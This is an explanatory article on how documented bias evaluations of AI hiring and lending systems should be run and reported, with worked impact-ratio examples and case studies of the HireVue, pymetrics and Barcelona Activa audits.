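# Documented bias evaluation of AI systems: what credible testing across protected attributes must show

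## What a bias evaluation measures

A bias evaluation of an AI system tests whether the system's decisions or mistakes differ across groups defined by race, sex, age, disability or a similar characteristic. Employers run such tests on software that screens job applicants, and lenders run them on models that decide who gets credit. An evaluation is documented when the people who ran it have written down its question, data, method, results and limits in enough detail for an outsider to check them.

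Much of the arithmetic used in bias evaluations predates AI. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US law against job discrimination, and four other federal bodies adopted common rules on hiring procedures. The EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines*, a set of questions and answers on those rules, explains how to compare the hiring rates of different groups. Statisticians supplied most of the other terms.

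### Scores, thresholds and outcomes

Most systems that undergo a bias evaluation make predictions. They take a person's details and produce a score, a number meant to track how likely some outcome is, such as repaying a loan. To turn the score into a decision, somebody has to set a decision threshold, the value at which the decision changes from no to yes.

*Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning, illustrates this with the body mass index, which involves no AI. The index is a person's weight in kilograms divided by the square of their height in metres. A doctor who treats everyone above 30 as at risk of diabetes is using the score to make a decision. Even in this simple system, errors are linked to group membership, because the index tends to be too high for tall people.

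The right threshold depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If wrongly accepting someone is as bad as wrongly rejecting someone, and the score is a true probability, then accepting everyone who scores above one half produces the fewest errors. If wrongly accepting someone is worse, the threshold should be higher. Two companies can therefore buy the same model, set different thresholds and make different decisions about the same person.

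To tell whether a decision was right, an evaluator needs data on what happened afterward, such as whether the borrower repaid. Machine-learning papers call this recorded outcome the target. A group's base rate is the share of its members who actually have the property in question. If 500 of 1,000 applicants are qualified for a job, their base rate of qualification is 50%.

Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, called the field's terminology "wildly inconsistent", and two of the inconsistencies can reverse a result's meaning or make it meaningless. Some authors use "base rate" for a group's share of the data, which doesn't measure how many of its members are qualified. The word "positive" also varies. In hiring, it usually means that the applicant gets through. In models that predict loan default, the positive class is usually default, so a false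 positive is a reliable borrower whom the model marks as a bad risk. Anyone comparing false positive rates from two evaluations has to check which event the evaluators counted as positive.

### Protected attributes and their proxies

A protected attribute is a personal characteristic on which law or policy forbids unfair treatment. In the United States, the list includes race, sex, religion, disability and place of birth. Technical papers often use the term "sensitive attribute" or "sensitive variable" instead.

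Keeping a protected attribute out of a system's data is seldom enough to prevent bias, because other variables carry much of the same information. A variable that stands in for another is called a proxy. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a bank that trains a system on twenty years of loans. The data omit skin colour but include postcodes, which the system learns to use to predict default. Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, mentions the high school an applicant attended, which may track race, and time spent on paternity leave, which may track sex. Outcomes have proxies too. For example, a health system might use a patient's past spending to stand in for medical need.

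A proxy can be a combination of many variables. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out that, when they wrote, visiting Pinterest had a small correlation with being female in the United States. One such visit is weak evidence of a person's gender, but a full browsing history contains many weak signals that together can identify it fairly accurately. Deleting the attribute from a large dataset may therefore change almost nothing, because the learning algorithm can recover it from the other features and arrive at practically the same rule. Researchers call this a redundant encoding.

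Regulators have not said how strongly a variable must be linked to a protected group to count as a proxy. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, a paper from the lending company Upstart, shows that the most natural cut-off, a fixed percentage, works badly for small groups. Under such a rule, a lender might flag any variable that has a value, such as a particular postcode, at which at least 95% of people belong to the protected group. If that group makes up half of all applicants, the postcode has to be 19 times as common among members as among everyone else to be flagged. If the group makes up 3% of applicants, the postcode has to be about 614 times as common, so the lender would miss nearly every proxy for a small minority. Sharma proposes fixing the multiple and letting the percentage vary. With the multiple held at 19, a postcode counts as a proxy for the 3% group once members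 make up about 37% of its residents.

Removing every proxy makes predictions less accurate, because many proxies are also good evidence. For example, the length of someone's credit history helps a lender predict repayment, but it also partly reveals the person's age. A lender can drop the variable and predict less well, keep it and accept the risk, or, as Sharma suggests, alter its values so that they reveal less about age but still help the prediction. Whichever the lender chooses, leaving a protected attribute out of the inputs proves little about how the groups fare. An evaluator has to count the results for each group, which requires data on the attribute that the developer left out.

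### Unequal treatment and unequal effect

People may call a decision discriminatory for either of two reasons. The first is that the decision-maker treated someone differently because of a protected attribute, which US lawyers call disparate treatment and which is usually called direct discrimination elsewhere. The second is that a rule that applies to everyone and does not mention a particular group still disadvantages that group more than others. This is disparate impact, or indirect discrimination. Its measurable sign is adverse impact, a substantially lower selection rate for one group under such a neutral rule.

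The EEOC's example of a neutral rule is an employer's policy of rejecting anyone with an arrest record. In the example, the policy disqualifies 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of non-Hispanic white people. The agencies would find adverse impact even though the employer applies the same rule to every applicant and does not consider ethnicity.

Proxies make it harder to distinguish a neutral rule from a decision based on a protected attribute. If a bank rejects people by postcode, it can call the rule neutral, but a rejected applicant can argue that postcode stands in for race. Fagan finds no clear test in US law for when using such a variable is acceptable.

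Group-level results are much better evidence of unequal effects than of unequal treatment. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes a model that favours a group on one feature and penalises the same group on another. The two effects can cancel, leaving both groups with equal selection rates even though the model applies different standards to their members. Conversely, a large gap in selection rates does not prove that a person or model used the protected attribute.

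### One tool, two groups

An invented example shows how the main measures work. An employer receives 1,000 applications from group A and 1,000 from group B. Of these applicants, 500 in group A and 300 in group B are qualified. In both groups, a screening tool passes 80% of the qualified applicants and 20% of the unqualified ones. A pass counts as a positive. The example assumes that everyone's qualification is known, though real employers rarely learn how the people they rejected would have done.

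| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qualified | 500 | 300 |
| Qualified, passed (true positives) | 400 | 240 |
| Qualified, rejected (false negatives) | 100 | 60 |
| Unqualified, passed (false positives) | 100 | 140 |
| Unqualified, rejected (true negatives) | 400 | 560 |
| **Selection rate** | 50% | 38% |
| **True positive rate** | 80% | 80% |
| **False positive rate** | 20% | 20% |
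| **Share of those passed who are qualified** | 80% | 63% |

The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision. In group A, the tool passes 400 qualified and 100 unqualified people, or 500 out of 1,000 (50%). In group B, it passes 240 qualified and 140 unqualified people, or 380 out of 1,000 (38%).

The true positive rate is the share of qualified people whom the tool passes. It is 80% in both groups (400 of 500 in group A and 240 of 300 in group B). The false positive rate is the share of unqualified people whom the tool passes. It is 20% in both groups (100 of 500 in group A and 140 of 700 in group B).

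The last row shows the share of people who passed who are qualified, which statisticians call the positive predictive value, or precision. It is 80% in group A (400 of 500) and 63% in group B (240 of 380). If Y is the recorded outcome and Ŷ is the tool's decision, the positive predictive value is P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1), the probability that a person who passes is qualified. The true positive rate is P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1), the probability that a qualified person passes. People easily confuse the two, but in group B the true positive rate is 80% and the positive predictive value is 63%.

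The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. For group B it is 38 divided by 50, or 0.76.

The vendor of this tool could report that its error rates are identical for both groups. An advocate for group B could report that its members pass only about three-quarters as often as members of group A. A manager who interviews the people the tool has passed would find that more than a third of those from group B are unqualified, compared with a fifth of those from group A. All three findings are true of the same 2,000 decisions. Each measure is the basis of a fairness criterion, and no tool can meet all three criteria except in special cases.

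### The four-fifths rule

In the EEOC's procedure, an employer calculates impact ratios by dividing each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, then looks for any ratio below the well-known cut-off of four-fifths, or 0.8. In the agencies' example, an employer hires 60% of white, 51% of Black, 48% of Hispanic and 45% of American Indian applicants. The impact ratios are 0.85 for Black, 0.80 for Hispanic and 0.75 for American Indian applicants, and only the last points to adverse impact. The tool in the table, at 0.76, would also fall below the cut-off.

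The four-fifths rule is only a rule of thumb. The EEOC (2024), in the Code of Federal Regulations, states that enforcement agencies will "generally" treat a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact, and it allows exceptions both above and below that threshold. The arrest-record policy is an exception above it. The policy leaves 90% of Hispanic people and 96% of non-Hispanic white people eligible, an impact ratio of about 0.94, but it rejects Hispanic people two and a half times as often. The agencies treat this as adverse impact because the figures are national and the gap is large enough to matter in practice. An impact ratio is therefore least informative when a rule passes nearly everyone, because even a large disparity in rejection rates barely changes it.

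Small numbers create the opposite problem. An employer who hires three of 20 men and one of 10 women has selection rates of 15% and 10%, a ratio of 0.67. Four hires are too few to support a strong conclusion, and the agencies do not draw one from numbers this small.

A ratio also does not establish whether discrimination took place. The agencies describe the four-fifths rule as a basis for "an initial inference" and for asking the employer for more information. The rule's official standing is also uncertain. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the commission has sent a proposal to rescind the guidelines to the White House for review. The threshold is also used outside the law. Ferrara describes the standard practice as choosing one metric, computing it once on a test set and comparing the result with a fixed threshold such as four-fifths. An evaluator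 who does only this cannot tell how much of the gap is noise or whether a legitimate difference between applicants explains it.

### Why "is the system biased?" is not yet a question

Whether the tool in the table is biased depends on the metric. The tool treats both groups the same when measured by false positive rates, but it disadvantages group B when measured by impact ratio. Both calculations are correct, so rechecking them will not settle the disagreement.

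The result also depends on how the tool is used. Suppose the employer has fewer vacancies and raises the threshold, so that the tool passes 60% of qualified and 10% of unqualified applicants in each group. It now passes 350 people from group A and 250 from group B. The error rates are still equal across the groups, but the impact ratio has dropped from 0.76 to 0.71, even though the model and the applicants are the same.

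The result also depends on which groups an evaluation compares. A tool might pass 60% of Black men and white women but 40% of Black women and white men, with equal numbers from each of the four groups applying. Men and women would both pass at 50%, and so would Black and white applicants, yet Black women would pass only two-thirds as often as Black men. The EEOC's guidelines call on employers to compare the sexes and to compare racial and ethnic groups, but do not require them to compare combinations of the two, so an employer could follow the guidelines fully and still miss this pattern.

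An evaluator has to decide what "qualified" means. One evaluator might use a supervisor's rating after six months as the recorded outcome, while another might use whether the person still works there after a year. This choice doesn't affect the selection rates or the impact ratio, because neither uses the outcome, but it could change the true positive rates, the false positive rates and the share of qualified people among those the system passed.

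An evaluator therefore needs a more specific question than the one people usually ask. An example is "When this version of the tool screens applicants for warehouse jobs at a pass mark of 60, does it pass women who would complete their probation as often as men who would?"

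## Documented testing and general review

Companies often answer questions about bias with a general review, a statement or checklist recording that somebody considered the matter. Such a review contains no results for separate groups that anyone else could check. In a documented evaluation, the tester makes a specific claim that an outsider could disprove from the record if it were false. Customers cannot tell from a one-line statement whether the vendor tested carefully.

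Suppose the vendor of a hiring tool writes on its website, "Reviewed for bias, no issues found." The hypothetical record below describes a test of the same tool.

| Item | Entry in the record |
|---|---|
| System version | 3.2 |
| Intended use | Deciding which applicants for warehouse jobs get an interview, at a pass mark of 60 |
| Population | All 2,600 people who applied to one employer from January to June |
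| Attributes | Sex, from an optional question on the application form; no test for race, age or disability |
| Metric and reason | Impact ratio, because the employer wants to know whether women get interviews as often as men |
| Standard, fixed in advance | An impact ratio of at least 0.80 |
| Group sizes | 1,500 men and 900 women |
| Results | The tool passed 780 men (52%) and 414 women (46%); impact ratio 0.88, 95% confidence interval 0.81 to 0.96 |
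| Missing data | 200 applicants left the question about sex blank |
| Limits | One employer, one half-year; no information on which applicants were qualified |
| Tester and funding | An outside consultant, whom the vendor paid before seeing the results |
| Action taken | None; the vendor will repeat the test on version 3.3 |

An outsider with the application files could recount the passes, and a total of only 300 women would prove the record wrong. No recount could disprove the statement on the vendor's website, because the vendor never said which groups it compared or what it would have counted as an issue. Disabled applicants can see from the record that nobody tested how the tool treats them. If they read only the website statement, they might reasonably assume that somebody had.

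### What each item guards against

Recording the version guards against a vendor testing one model and selling another. Recording the intended use keeps readers from treating a good result in one use as evidence about another. US law already requires medical device makers to check each design against its intended use. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart et al., 2020) recommends learning from that practice, and notes that the same algorithm could carry very different risks when identifying cats than when identifying tumours. Recording the population prevents a similar mistake, since a tool may treat one employer's applicants evenly and another's unevenly.

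When reporting attributes, the tester has to state which groups the test compared and how people were assigned to them. Someone who guesses sex from a photograph will get some people wrong, so *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu et al., 2018) recommends using people's own descriptions of themselves or clearly labelling the data as other people's perceptions. The paper also recommends reporting results for combinations of attributes, and cites a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The company had hired many white women as secretaries and many Black men for its factories. The judges reasoned that because it hired many women and many Black people, it could not have discriminated against Black women.

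Testers who choose the metric or standard after seeing the results can pick one that the tool meets. Fixing the standard in advance also requires testers to decide who gets the benefit of the doubt. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, describe an audit as a hypothesis test, a statistical procedure that rejects a starting assumption only if the data against it are strong enough. They liken the assumption to a legal presumption, because whoever wants to overturn it must supply the evidence.

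In the invented record, the tool passes whether the tester presumes that it meets the standard or that it falls short, because the whole confidence interval (the range of ratios that fit the data once one allows for chance) lies above 0.80. With a quarter as many applicants and the same pass rates, the interval would run from about 0.75 to 1.05, and the tool would pass only if the tester presumed that it met the standard. The ratio would be 0.88 with either number of applicants, so a reader also needs the group sizes and the interval.

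The entry on missing data shows how far the result could shift. If the 200 applicants who left the question blank were all women and the tool rejected every one of them, the impact ratio would be 0.72, below the standard. That is unlikely, but a reader who did not know about the 200 could not consider it. The entry on limits notes that the tester had no information on who was qualified, so nobody can use the record to claim that the tool passes qualified women as often as qualified men.

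Knowing who ran a test and who paid for it helps readers judge the tester's competence and spot conflicts of interest. *HireVue IO Psychology Audit Executive Summary* (Landers, 2021), an audit of a company that sells interview software, begins with a section on Landers's credentials, including his doctorate and his work as an academic and private consultant. Reporting the last item, the action taken, makes it harder for a company to advertise a test while ignoring its findings.

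### Standard forms for the record

The best-known form of documentation is the model card, which Mitchell, Wu and colleagues designed as a one- or two-page document that accompanies a released model. The developer lists the model's version, its intended and unsuitable uses, the metrics and decision thresholds, the data, and the results for single groups and for combinations of groups. Readers can easily spot a blank section, but the developer fills in the card, and the proposal allows companies to withhold sensitive details.

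Raji and colleagues wanted companies to produce records before launch, while they could still abandon a product. In their framework, a team of employees works through five stages (scoping, mapping, collecting documents, testing and reflection), and the documents from each stage form the audit report. Employees can examine training data and unfinished models that companies usually hide from outsiders, but their findings go mainly to their employer, so the public may never see them.

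*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) adapts financial auditing methods for outside testers. It describes a "criterion audit", in which an independent, accredited auditor decides whether a system meets each requirement on a public list derived from a law or standard, and at least part of the outcome becomes public. The audit ends in a verdict, such as pass or fail, whereas an impact assessment usually ends in an open-ended list of risks. The auditor can test the system directly or check evidence that the company has gathered. The second approach can save effort when the company has its own audit team, but it makes the auditor more likely to approve the system without proper scrutiny.

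Systems that generate text or images need more detailed records, because the result can depend on how the tester words a request. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, showed this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model from 2024. They asked it about Christian and Muslim men and women in four occupations, using four styles of prompt. For each style, they measured how often the answers about each of the four groups contained stereotyped keywords, and took the highest rate. That rate was 23% when the model continued a story and 4% when it wrote a memo for a human resources department. An evaluator who flags any rate above 5% would therefore flag the model if the test used stories but not if it used memos. Even with the same prompts, the rate varied between 9.4% and 12.5% depending on the random seed, the number that sets the chance element in the model's output.

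Vladimirova and colleagues propose a Fairness Card on which evaluators would disclose choices such as the prompts, the number of samples, the scoring method and the treatment of refusals. Evaluators often discard refusals as missing data, which would hide the difference if a system refused requests about one religion more often than requests about another. Developers' current reports are hard to compare. According to Vladimirova and colleagues, the Mixtral report gives results from two bias tests, the GPT-5 report mentions one test, and the DeepSeek 3 report contains little or no discussion of bias.

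*Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (de Souza Santos, de Morais Leça and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 22 people working on four AI projects, including facial recognition and sign language translation, at one South American software company. Most of the fairness testing was improvised. Data scientists ran a model, adjusted it and ran it again, while the company's professional testers played only a small part.

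Some teams sought out people with different skin tones or generated artificial examples of groups missing from their data. Others relied on accuracy, precision and recall (the true positive rate), which reveal gaps between groups only when calculated separately for each group. Interviewees complained of poor data, unclear metrics and "pressure for rapid results". Evidence from one company cannot show how common these practices are, but a team that calculated only overall metrics could truthfully say it had tested for bias and still have no group results to publish.

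### What hiring vendors disclosed

In *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues (2019) examined what vendors of hiring tools told the public. They narrowed a list of 322 recruitment companies to 18 that sold algorithmic assessments of applicants. In April 2019 they searched those companies' websites, following every internal link, downloading reports and watching webinars. Fifteen vendors mentioned bias, seven discussed legal compliance or adverse impact, and only three named the four-fifths rule. One vendor, Knockri, called its AI unbiased because of its "full spectrum database", but no outsider could test that claim without knowing what the database contained.

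Only five of the 18 vendors gave any information on whether they had checked that their assessments worked, and two of those said only that they had. Good & Co. came closest to a documented evaluation. It published validation studies of its personality tests and a detailed analysis of score differences across demographic groups, but nothing similar for the algorithm that judged whether a candidate suited a company's culture. Raghavan and colleagues read only public material and acknowledge that vendors may have done more in private. Their counts measure how much a customer could check in 2019, not how biased the tools were.

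HireVue was one of the three vendors that named the four-fifths rule. In 2020 it hired O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), mathematician Cathy O'Neil's firm, and in January 2021 it released ORCAA's report. *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers a single use of HireVue's software, in which ready-made assessments scored early-career candidates on eight qualities, such as adaptability, based on recorded interview answers and games. The highest-ranked candidates went on to an interview, the lowest-ranked were rejected, and a human reviewer considered the rest. ORCAA excluded the custom assessments that HireVue builds for individual clients and warned that the use it examined was "not necessarily common or representative of HireVue's business overall".

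In its press release, HireVue (2021) called the same assessment "a representative use case". It quoted ORCAA's conclusion that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues" but omitted the warning. In *Industry leadership*, a blog post published the same day, the company's chief data scientist, Zuloaga (2021), wrote of "a representative pre-built assessment", a narrower claim that is easier to reconcile with ORCAA's report. Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021) reports the chief executive's estimate that only about 20% of HireVue's clients used any of its predictive software.

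ORCAA's report describes its scope and method in detail and includes the rule HireVue applied. HireVue treated an impact ratio above 0.8 as reassuring only with at least 50 people in each group and 400 overall, and it would not release an assessment if the gap was both large and statistically significant. But the report contains no group sizes, pass rates or impact ratios for any real assessment. The only pass rates in it, 75% for men and 70% for women, illustrate the formula.

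ORCAA's audit helped to uncover a difference between ethnic groups in how often HireVue's software set aside videos for human scoring. The software set aside about 5% of all videos because they had too little content. ORCAA reports that HireVue closed the gap by having the algorithm score very short answers, but gives neither the old rates nor the new ones. It also states that it accepted HireVue's assurances about such fixes without verifying them.

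An outsider therefore cannot check the conclusion about fairness. Under the definitions used here, ORCAA produced a carefully documented general review. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* similarly suggests that under clear professional standards the work might count only as "a case study or review".

HireVue defended itself in The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021). Zuloaga said ORCAA had asked to focus on a single use, and that the assessment overlapped substantially with those most HireVue candidates took. ORCAA did not examine the software's code or training data, but Zuloaga said HireVue had not restricted its access. HireVue also said it had made the report public, although Brookings notes that the company placed it behind a nondisclosure agreement.

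### Who tests, and what they can see

An auditor who depends on clients for income has a reason not to upset them. Brookings recommends that companies pay before they receive the results, have no other financial ties to the auditor and leave the auditor free to publish. It cites an audit of pymetrics, another hiring vendor, by Northeastern University researchers, who received their funding before delivering results and kept the right to report publicly. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* also allows auditors to take fees from the company they audit if there are strict safeguards against conflicts of interest, as in financial auditing.

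O'Neil told The Markup that she most often lost work because lawyers feared an audit would uncover a problem their company could not fix, leaving it without "plausible deniability". Rumman Chowdhury, who founded the auditing company Parity, said she had turned down jobs when companies insisted on reviewing her audits before publication.

Even independent testers can examine only what they have access to. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four kinds of access:

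- **Black-box:** testers choose inputs and see the outputs.
- **Grey-box:** testers also see some of the model's inner workings.
- **White-box:** testers have full access to the model, including its parameters.
- **Outside-the-box:** testers see material about how the company built and uses the model, such as training data, documentation and the results of internal tests.

A tester who knows which group each person belongs to needs only the system's outputs to measure a gap between groups. Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access, because the outputs come from the actual system that people will face. Training data can't replace this access, since developers can build models that behave very differently from the same data.

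An auditor needs a company's records to learn why it built a system in a certain way, because an auditor cannot determine this from outputs alone. Those reasons matter because much of US law takes intent into account. Cen and Alur give the example of Facebook, which around 2017 gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes in one of its formulas for ranking posts. Facebook's data scientists later found that posts attracting the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An auditor who had seen the formula could have asked the company sooner to justify the weighting.

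Casper and colleagues consider black-box access too weak for a rigorous audit because a tester can try only a tiny share of possible inputs, and a developer who knows the test can change the model's answers to it without correcting the underlying fault. Cen and Alur agree that some questions require further access, so the two papers differ mainly over how often auditors need it. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to disclose what access they had, because readers cannot interpret a clean result without knowing how thoroughly the auditor could test the model.

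The quality of the data matters as much as the kind of access. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) trained models to predict reoffending and public health insurance coverage, then simulated audits of them. Auditors who received only the numbers of right and wrong decisions for each group usually reached the correct conclusion, even when the company had added random noise to protect privacy. In a real investigation in 2021, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights used only such counts to compare how a tax authority's fraud-detection algorithm treated men and women claiming childcare allowance. Its analysis served in legal proceedings as evidence of indirect discrimination.

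Records of individuals allow a deeper analysis, but flaws in them can mislead an auditor. In one simulation, the true gap between the groups was seven percentage points, but more than 10% of samples of 1,000 people, and 25% of samples of 500, showed the wrong group as disadvantaged. When the researchers deleted just 1% of the most important values for the disadvantaged group, only 72% of the estimates stayed within the range produced by the complete data.

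Synthetic records, which software generates to resemble real people without exposing anyone's details, gave the worst results. They led auditors to underestimate every real disparity, and records from one generator, PrivBayes, made groups look equal however large the true gap was. Zaccour and colleagues warn that an organisation could hand over poor data, claim credit for transparency and keep a disparity hidden.

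### Can documentation become a cover?

Filling in forms can become a ritual, or a way to protect a company from criticism. Vladimirova and colleagues acknowledge the fear that their Fairness Card would encourage "compliance theater". An evaluator could complete every field truthfully after picking prompts on which the model does well. Raji and colleagues see a similar danger in checklists and advise against yes-or-no questions, preferring to have engineers describe how they assessed a risk. Outside auditors do not remove the problem. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* cites the scholar Michael Power's "regress of mistrust", in which people who doubt a company turn to an auditor, then doubt the auditor and want another one to check the first.

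Vladimirova and colleagues reply that the card standardises what evaluators disclose but not what counts as fair, so readers can see the choices behind a result and dispute them. The HireVue case supports this. HireVue used its audit for publicity, but critics could show that it had overstated the audit's scope because ORCAA had written the scope down. If the report had said only "no issues found", critics would have had nothing to check HireVue's claims against.

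However, even a good audit may not make a company act, as Raji told The Markup. In 2021, the publication found that no industry standards or regulations held auditors or their clients to account.

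## Why the evaluation must fit one use case

An employer who buys a hiring tool needs to know how the tool treats its own applicants. The vendor usually has data from many customers and may publish one combined result, which can be calculated correctly and still describe none of them. An evaluation should therefore cover a single use case, meaning one version of a system, used for one decision, on one population, at one decision threshold. Changing any of these can create a disparity, remove it or shift it to a different group.

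### How pooling hides and creates disparities

Suppose a tool screens applicants for a warehouse job and an office job. For each job, 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply.

| | Group A passed | Group B passed | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 (B passes less often) |
| Office job | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 (A passes less often) |
| Both jobs pooled | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |

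The pooled selection rate is 50% for both groups, so the pooled impact ratio is 1. Yet in each job, one group passes two-thirds as often as the other. Group B's success in the office job does not help its members who were rejected for the warehouse job.

Pooling can also produce a disparity that exists in neither job, an example of Simpson's paradox. Suppose the tool now passes 60% of all warehouse applicants and 20% of all office applicants, regardless of group. If 80 members of group A apply for the warehouse job and 20 for the office job, 52 of them pass. If 20 members of group B apply for the warehouse job and 80 for the office job, 28 pass, and the pooled impact ratio is 0.54. The whole gap comes from which jobs people applied for. It may still deserve attention, for instance if recruiters steer group B toward the office job, but changing how the tool scores people within each job would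 be the wrong remedy.

### Four million applications, one position at a time

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) found that pooling data had concealed disparities in real hiring decisions. The study covered about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. One vendor, pymetrics, screened all the applications and gave the researchers the data, but could not edit or veto their work.

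Applicants to these positions played 12 or 16 online games, which pymetrics designed to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The model gave every applicant a score between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommended those who scored above 0.5. On average, it recommended 58% of a position's applicants. Bommasani and colleagues treat the others as rejected, because a typical position drew about 2,400 applications, too many for people to read.

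Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of white, 56.8% of Hispanic, 53.3% of Asian and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest rate gives an impact ratio of 0.90, well above the four-fifths threshold. In a pooled analysis published earlier, pymetrics' own researchers also found no difference large enough to prompt scrutiny under US rules.

Bommasani and colleagues then examined each position separately, leaving out those where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race. They counted a position as showing adverse impact only if a group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the difference in rates was significant at the 5% level in a z-test, which compares the gap between two rates with the gaps that chance usually produces. Because hundreds of tests will produce some false alarms, they also applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which aims to keep false alarms to 5% of the positions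 flagged.

| Group | Pooled impact ratio | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | Adverse impact after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.90 | 772 | 17.6% | 10.6% |
| Asian | 0.91 | 883 | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| Hispanic | 0.97 | 748 | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| White | 1.00 | 877 | 1.9% | 0.5% |

The 10.6% for Black applicants amounts to 82 positions with adverse impact. These positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants, and 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. The researchers' own article for Stanford HAI, *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, gives the 26% as a share of applicants, but the paper's figure counts applications. Positions with adverse impact against Asian applicants received 14.7% of applications from that group. If pymetrics had recommended both groups at the rate of the most selected group in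 the affected positions, another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people would have gone forward.

Most of this was hidden when the researchers combined positions by type of occupation. The impact ratios for Black and Asian applicants then fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering. Testing each model once would not have been enough either. Pymetrics used about 555 models for the 1,746 positions, including 42 that were used for more than one company, and the same model can have a different impact ratio at each company because different people apply.

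The earlier Northeastern University audit, which pymetrics funded, was more reassuring. The researchers inspected seven models and confirmed that pymetrics had constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. This is compatible with the later results, because a model can select groups at similar rates in the vendor's test data but at different rates among the people who later apply for a particular job. Seven models are also a small sample of 555.

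About 60% of applicants in the study did not state their race. Bommasani and colleagues expect this to make their totals too low, because they could not count every affected applicant and had to leave out positions with too little data. The selection rates could be too high or too low if people who state their race score differently from people who don't. The researchers had no information on who would have done the job well, so their results concern only selection rates and do not establish that any employer broke the law. They studied one vendor, whose games may behave differently from software that reads CVs.

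They also assumed a single threshold. Some clients saw applicants sorted into three colours or five bands instead of a yes or no. An employer who interviewed only people in the top band was in effect using a threshold higher than 0.5, and would need its impact ratios calculated separately.

A position-by-position test cannot detect harm that builds up across employers. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% received no recommendation from pymetrics. If the ten decisions were independent, the average rejection rate of about 42% would produce that result for only about one person in 6,000. Applicants could take the games only once every 330 days, so pymetrics often judged a person's applications on the same gameplay. For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which other researchers had sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. There,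 the share of applicants whom every company turned down was close to what independent decisions would produce. Investigating repeated rejection requires a separate evaluation that follows individuals from one employer to the next.

### Which stage of the process

A selection process can fail the four-fifths rule even if every stage passes. If group B passes each of three stages at 90% of group A's rate, its overall impact ratio is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.73. Gaps in opposite directions can also cancel out, so an uneven shortlist can still lead to equal hiring rates.

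Barcelona's city council runs an employment service, Barcelona Activa, that finds candidates for local employers through a commercial search platform called TalentClue. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, audited about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy, dating from September 2017 to September 2022. The audit divides the process into seven stages:

1. An employer submits a vacancy.
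2. Barcelona Activa assigns the vacancy to an analyst.
3. The analyst turns the employer's requirements into search terms.
4. The analyst searches TalentClue.
5. TalentClue returns a set of matching profiles.
6. The analyst reviews the profiles and draws up a shortlist.
7. The employer interviews candidates and decides whom to hire.

Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. These shares imply that women's hiring rate was about 93% of men's. An evaluator who compared only registered candidates with hires would have reported no adverse impact by sex.

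The shortlisting rates were less even:

| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |

Part of the difference between women and men arose before anyone drew up a shortlist. The vacancies matched to women had an average minimum salary of €16,492, compared with €17,639 for men, and women's average was lower in 15 of the 20 sectors. The equal shortlisting rates for low-paid jobs don't show why the search matched women to lower-paid jobs. The records also contain no candidates aged 55 and over, although people of that age make up 15.6% of the city's workforce. An impact ratio can't reveal their absence, because a group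 without candidates has no selection rate. Galdón-Clavell acknowledges that this group may be missing because of how the dataset was cut or cleaned.

The audit cannot establish what caused these differences. TalentClue's owner told neither the auditor nor Barcelona Activa how the platform matches and ranks candidates. Analysts can filter candidates by sex and age, but the service kept no record of whether they did, or of the search terms they chose. Galdón-Clavell also had no data on skills or experience, and 24% of the records lacked the candidate's gender. The figure for hires is also uncertain, because Barcelona Activa does not systematically collect information on what employers do with its shortlists.

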